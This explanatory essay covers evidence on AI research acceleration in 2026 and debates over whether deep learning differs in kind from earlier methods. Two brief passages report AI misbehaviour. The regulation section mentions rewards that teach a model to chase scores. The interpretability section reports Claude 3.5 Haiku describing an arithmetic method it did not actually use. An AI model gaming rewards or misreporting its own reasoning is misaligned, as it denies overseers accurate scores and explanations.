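Public information supports the first part of that account. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining in that time, so it had unused room to train larger models. On this reading, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then caught up in compute through a few larger runs. The timing fits, because five or six months passed between that model and GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that a very large run takes three to four months.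 gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

If gw is right, the steep line combines research and compute from several years and is weak evidence of the pace of either in 2026. The flat years before it would partly result from one company's difficulties, and extending the new slope far into the future would be a mistake.

Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a program cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 900. The average is 0.90 if the file has 1,000 tokens and 1.00 if it has 900 longer ones, although the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI switched to longer tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some progress in 2024 and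 made the early line too flat, but it could not have produced the fall two years later.

The choice of test text could also introduce error. A company that trains on more code will predict code better without improving equally at everything else, and OpenAI warns that its code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 for a similar reason. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely to explain the curve. Microsoft has since measured one of its own models on the same sample with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes an outright error in the recent figures less likely, though it cannot confirm the slope.

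### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The case for AI assistance is stronger at Anthropic, where METR, an outside group, examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute and AI use, and interviewed employees, from August to October 2026. Its main finding, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the capability scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

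METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts METR's estimate at about 80 percent. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 would attribute 0.72 to AI, so without AI help Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace. The 80 percent is a judgment that METR calls substantially uncertain, and it is not based on an experiment comparing work with and without AI assistance.

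The 1.9 is also less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

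The estimate rests partly on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, the large model of April 2026. The internal models rule out that explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a milder acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the points quite well.

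A larger training run could explain the jump itself. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Mythos might reflect an increase in compute too large to repeat. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a guess of around 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos's training, roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend but perhaps above Anthropic's own. METR saw the actual figures, so its finding on training compute deserves more weight than these guesses.

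*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, presents a more serious challenge. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The leading edge of the field did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The lower figure for all developers together is compatible with this. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

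Direct measures of how much AI helps vary widely. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive on average, far more than the acceleration in the models they were building. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and takes some part in more than 90 percent. Faster coding may not speed up research equally if people still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

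In one public test, AI agents working alone had achieved little by mid-2026. METR let six models try to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record set in March, with up to $10,000 for each run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1 and 1.5 percent. This is weak evidence about Anthropic, whose researchers worked alongside newer models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do for research, because records from inside OpenAI and Google show it completing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. If so, capability scores may also overstate how much faster useful ability is growing.

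Outsiders cannot work out from METR's published evidence how much each factor contributed to the speedup, because Anthropic's redactions cover the evidence needed to do so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended withholding "exactly what is driving the speedup" as commercially sensitive and as a possible roadmap for competitors. METR could still publish its conclusions, including one unwelcome to Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that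 the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

### Could research speed up without more compute?

If AI is already finding better methods, progress could feed on itself, because better methods produce models that find the next methods sooner. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before and makes AI twice as fast at research. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third 6.75. If each doubling makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the second takes almost 14 months and progress slows down. In a July 2026 piece in METR's *Notes*, Whitfill and Cunningham discuss a new paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself.

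The need for experiments could break the loop even if AI has plenty of ideas. Researchers have to test methods by training models, and methods that help only at large scale need large tests. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. But he notes that the field has overlooked simple insights for years at a time, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this assessment and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind it.

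AI agents that do research also use compute. Infobae reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at the same time when it examined its monitoring system. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it does not separate the effect of AI's ideas from the effect of the compute these agents use. Progress could therefore speed up without training compute growing any faster, and still depend on many chips.

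### What a limit on training compute would catch

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Such thresholds rest on the assumption that the strongest models are also the ones that took the most compute to train.

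According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. If that count follows the legal definition, most of these models individually fall below California's threshold. Any that used more than 10²⁵ would still exceed the European threshold. A single larger model is enough to make a company a "frontier developer" under SB 53, so the law could still apply to Anthropic, but duties tied to particular models might not cover some capable ones.

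A fixed threshold also becomes a less reliable measure of ability as methods improve. If efficiency rises threefold a year, which is the low end of the main estimates, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the same drop will take one year. The threshold also excludes compute spent on answers, so a developer could make a model more capable by letting it reason longer without bringing it closer to the threshold.

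Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would account for improvements in pretraining methods. But Kaplan points out that it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It could also push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support such limits but consider other proposals better (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They note that an extremely capable model built never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weak. Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model with direct measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and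 have laboratories wait before using a new model to build the next one.

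## Whether deep learning differs in kind

Whether deep learning works on a new principle depends on what the machines do when they learn and when they answer.

### The same parts

A language model of 2026 still relies on the weighted sums and error-driven corrections that Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hoff used around 1960. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, counts the linear regression of Gauss and Legendre, from around 1800, as the first neural network. LeCun (2026) describes the Transformer as a stack of associative memory modules, and the engineer Karl Steinbuch was already building associative memories in 1961. Bottou (2017), in the *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, writes that neural network research died twice and came back "under the deep learning brand".

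In 1988, two years after the famous paper on backpropagation, Minsky and Papert wrote in an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* that "little of significance had changed since 1969". They regarded backpropagation as only a way to compute a gradient, still subject to the known limits of improving a solution in small steps. They also doubted that the results of small demonstrations would hold on larger problems. In 1969 they had observed that learning machines did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse on harder ones, and that making the machine larger or running it longer usually helped little.

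The doubt was reasonable at the time. In the 1986 network that detected symmetry in six inputs, the weight sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4. If that pattern continued, the largest weight for a row of 400 inputs would have to be 2¹⁹⁹ times the smallest, a 60-digit number. But two hidden units for each pair of inputs could detect symmetry with small weights, so the difficulty came from that particular solution, not from layered networks in general. The observation about size has not held for deep networks either, since their loss falls predictably as compute grows.

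### Curve fitting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a different case for continuity. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he called deep learning's achievements "just curve fitting", though he was impressed by how many problems it solved. Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Because a barometer falls before a storm, a program can use records of both to forecast storms, but those records do not show whether pushing the needle down by hand would cause one. Pearl considered it a mathematical fact that associations alone cannot answer such questions.

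The charge accurately describes how the perceptron, AlexNet and language models are all trained, but what a fitted curve can do depends on the data. Pearl withdrew part of the argument in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, because text contains statements about causes that a model can learn. He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had held his fire. After several prompts, ChatGPT answered that the other soldier's shot would have been enough to kill him, and Pearl graded the answer A+.

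Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, because he expected it to need the same coaching again on a similarly structured problem about inoculations. That prediction concerned one program from 2023. In 2018 he had named a robot scientist that plans experiments as the next step. By 2026 Claude, still trained by gradient descent, was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development.

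### Learned features

Those who argue that deep learning differs in kind from earlier methods cite the features that deep networks learn in their hidden layers. Researchers can test how much this learning matters by giving a modern network random features and training only its last layer, which is roughly Rosenblatt's design on modern hardware.

Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros published such a comparison in 2017, as a baseline for another experiment. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained a single-layer classifier on the output of each to label ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of photographs for which each classifier's top-ranked label was correct.

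| Layer supplying the features | Random weights | Weights trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.6% | 19.3% |
| Second | 17.1% | 36.3% |
| Third | 16.9% | 44.2% |
| Fourth | 16.3% | 48.3% |
| Fifth | 14.1% | 50.5% |

Every additional layer improves the features when the weights are trained, but layers after the second make them worse when the weights are random. Both columns use the same architecture and photographs, so the difference comes from training the hidden layers.

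The advantage of training the hidden layers depends on having enough data. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues at New York University used a collection with only 30 training pictures per category. Random features gave almost 63 percent accuracy and trained ones just over 65. A 1960s laboratory, with its small sets of pictures, might have tried training the hidden layers and seen little reason to continue. Rosenblatt's simulations with four connections per unit had shown about as small a benefit from training them.

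### More weights than examples

According to classical statistics, a model with too many adjustable numbers will overfit, but deep networks seem to be an exception. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs with random labels, and it memorized every label. Although it could memorize the whole training set, the same network classified about 86 percent of new photographs correctly when trained on the correct labels, even without the usual measures against overfitting.

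Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described the underlying pattern in 2019 and called it double descent. In one experiment, they trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of features. As the number approached 10,000, the error on new digits rose to about 88 percent, hardly better than guessing. With more features the error fell again, and at 60,000 it was below 4 percent.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a program has to output 1 for an example with the features (1, 1) and 0 for one with the features (1, 1.1). Only the weights 11 and −10 fit both exactly, and with them a change of 0.1 in the second feature moves the output by 1. Now add a third feature, which is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second. Many sets of weights now fit, and the smallest is about 0.55, 0.45 and −1.04. With these weights, the same change in the second feature moves the output by only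 about 0.04. When there are just enough features to fit the examples, only one set of weights does so, and those weights may be very large. With more features, the program can fit the same examples using smaller weights, so its output changes less when a feature changes slightly.

Double descent is weaker evidence for a new kind of machine than it first appears, because it does not need depth. The features in Belkin's experiment were random and fixed, and only the last layer of weights was trained, as in a perceptron. The Widrow-Hoff rule, started from zero with small steps, finds the smallest weights that fit the training data. Double descent also occurs in deep networks, especially when some training labels are wrong. Researchers in the 1960s could hardly have discovered it with machines like the Mark I, which had 512 trainable weights.

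### Learning from the prompt

A perceptron learns by changing its weights, and once trained it gives the same answer to the same picture. A large language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text it receives, while its weights stay fixed. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI tested this with puzzles that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. In one, the model had to recover a word whose letters were separated by random punctuation and spaces. It solved 8 percent of these puzzles from an instruction alone, 45 percent after one solved example and 67 percent with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, up to about 100.

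Pretraining sets limits on this ability. GPT-3 correctly recovered words spelled backward less than 1 percent of the time, no matter how many examples it had.

Nothing from the 1960s worked this way, though the ability is older than GPT-3. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained an LSTM that could then learn new mathematical functions from examples with its weights frozen. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, which amounts to a correction by the old Widrow-Hoff rule. Researchers dispute whether large language models actually do this.

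### Can a network recombine what it knows?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of machine for thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity. A symbolic program that stores the first sentence as loves(John, Mary) already has every part it needs for the second. Nothing in a neural network's design prevents it from having weights that handle one sentence but not the other.

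Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the argument concerned why minds always behave systematically, and never denied that a network could. In their example of a language with only four sentences, a list of the four would work, but it would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three.

Symbolic structure alone does not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa showed that a system can build its thoughts from parts and still lack some of the combinations. For instance, a grammar can allow "John" as the subject of "loves" but never as its object. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that such grammars are possible, but reply that these grammars need an extra, arbitrary restriction,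 while a network needs extra work to become systematic.

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the disputed question by training recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, their best overall network got 99.8 percent right. In another test, the training set included "jump" only as a one-word command, but it had thousands of longer commands using other verbs. No network got more than about 1 percent right on new commands such as "jump twice".

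Their 2023 method kept a standard Transformer and changed its training. The network was trained on a long series of miniature languages, each of which gave the same made-up words new meanings. In one language, "fep" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the previous disc three times". Each input contained some phrases with their translations and a new phrase to translate. Because memorized meanings didn't carry over to the next language, the network had to learn each word's meaning from the prompt, much as GPT-3 did. It translated about 82 percent of the test phrases correctly, compared with 81 percent for human volunteers and 58 percent for GPT-4.

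Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They built 100 new phrases from the same three rules and tried every way of assigning words to colors. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. The choice of color should have made no difference, but for one phrase the network was right 62 percent of the time when the word missing from the longer examples meant green and only 16 percent when it meant yellow.

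The network also did not generalize far beyond its training. Its training languages had rules for repeating a disc two to eight times, and it could not learn a rule for repeating one nine times or just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network on languages without fourfold repetition, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, even though its training had included three and five repetitions.

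These results count heavily against the claim that the 2023 method solved the problem. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that refuting Fodor and Pylyshyn would take a training method that reliably produces systematic networks, not just one such network, and that the 2023 method does not do this. However, people also make mistakes on such tasks, and nobody has tested them on the new phrases. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), networks trained this way match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do.

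The retest also provides little evidence about the largest models of 2026, because it used a small network trained only on miniature languages. Large models now write long programs and formal proofs in which a misplaced symbol causes an error. This is good evidence that trained networks can behave systematically over a wide range, but it does not explain why training produces this behavior, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question.

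### Where the knowledge sits

The contrast with expert systems is sharper than the contrast with perceptrons.

| | Expert system | Perceptron | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge sits | In separate rules | In fixed features and one layer of trained weights | In the weights of every layer |
| Who puts it there | Specialists and programmers | A designer or chance supplies the features, and training sets the last weights | Training, using examples that people choose, write or label |
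| How to inspect it | Read the rules behind an answer | Check which features have large weights | Experiment on the network's internal values |

In 1969 Minsky and Papert doubted that a network's knowledge is spread throughout it. They suspected that when a machine succeeded, a relatively small part of it was responsible. Researchers can now look for such parts. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features computed the approximate sum, while another computed its last digit. But when the model was prompted to explain its method, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school. MYCIN, by contrast, could display the actual rules it had used. Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

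A system can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is readable. XCON became hard to change even though anyone at Digital could read its rules. But an engineer could still correct a known mistake in XCON by editing a rule, whereas correcting a network usually means training it further and checking what else has changed.

### Networks that work with proof checkers

Some systems combine both approaches, and researchers call them neuro-symbolic. AlphaGo joined trained networks to a programmed search. DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, uses Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic.

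*DeepMind's latest* describes how the team applied the AlphaZero method to proving theorems by treating it as another game. The network suggests the next step, the proof checker Lean checks whether it is valid, and a search follows the promising lines. A completed proof counts as a win. Because people had written little mathematics in Lean, the team used a language model to translate ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but a mistranslated problem can still be useful for practice. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the resulting system, AlphaProof, solved three of the six problems and a companion program solved a fourth, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

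Machine checking became indispensable in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts "fuzzy and statistical" AI models with Lean's checker, which belongs to an older style of computation. The checker has versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all.

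The proof is completely explicit, like an expert system's rules, but nearly impossible to read. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. It also quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who objects that mathematics is about why something is true, which this proof does not explain.

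The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for three decades that neural networks and symbolic programs need to be combined. His *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* claims that recent systems have proved him right, since leading language models do better when they can write and run ordinary code. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a 2025 Apple study in which language models solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks but failed with many. A short conventional program solves it with any number. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also supports Marcus's view, because nobody could have trusted it without an exact checker.

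AI researcher Andrew Lampinen replies in The Decoder that treating a network as an assistant to an exact symbolic solver gets intelligence "precisely backwards". People learn to use mathematical notation and languages such as Lean as tools, and he thinks a learning machine can do the same.

Several results favor Lampinen. In 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that other entrants used Lean, so both approaches worked. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about points one unit apart. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that this was a general model, not one fine-tuned for mathematics. Marcus had instead predicted,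 in his 2024 essay *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, that generative AI would "soon flame out".

Belle and Marcus call neuro-symbolic AI a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Marcus is right that the approach has won if it includes every network that can run a program. But the results on the Olympiad and the Erdős conjecture refute the claim that networks cannot do difficult mathematics without a symbolic component.

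Lean also does not do what the rules did in MYCIN. Its kernel contains logic but no advice about which step to try, so the trained network provides that advice. The closest thing to an expert system is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, which hundreds of volunteers have written by hand and which AlphaProof's proofs build on.

### Rival histories

Marcus presents the history as that of a good idea that powerful people in machine learning tried to suppress. Neural network researchers, the "connectionists", used to tell much the same story about themselves. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how the symbolic camp long mocked and ostracized them. Papert, who was in the symbolic camp, made fun of the connectionists' story in his fairy tale about two sister sciences.

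Cardon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of machine by what people supply. A symbolic machine receives rules and data and produces answers. An "inductive machine" receives data and answers and produces a rule for getting from the data to the answers. Perceptrons and deep networks are both inductive machines, while expert systems are symbolic.

This also makes "artificial intelligence" an awkward name for deep learning. In Cardon and colleagues' view, massive data and computing power allowed deep learning to revive the adaptive machines of cybernetics, the study of feedback and self-regulation that flourished in the 1940s and 1950s. John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, later wrote that he had chosen the term partly to avoid an association with cybernetics.
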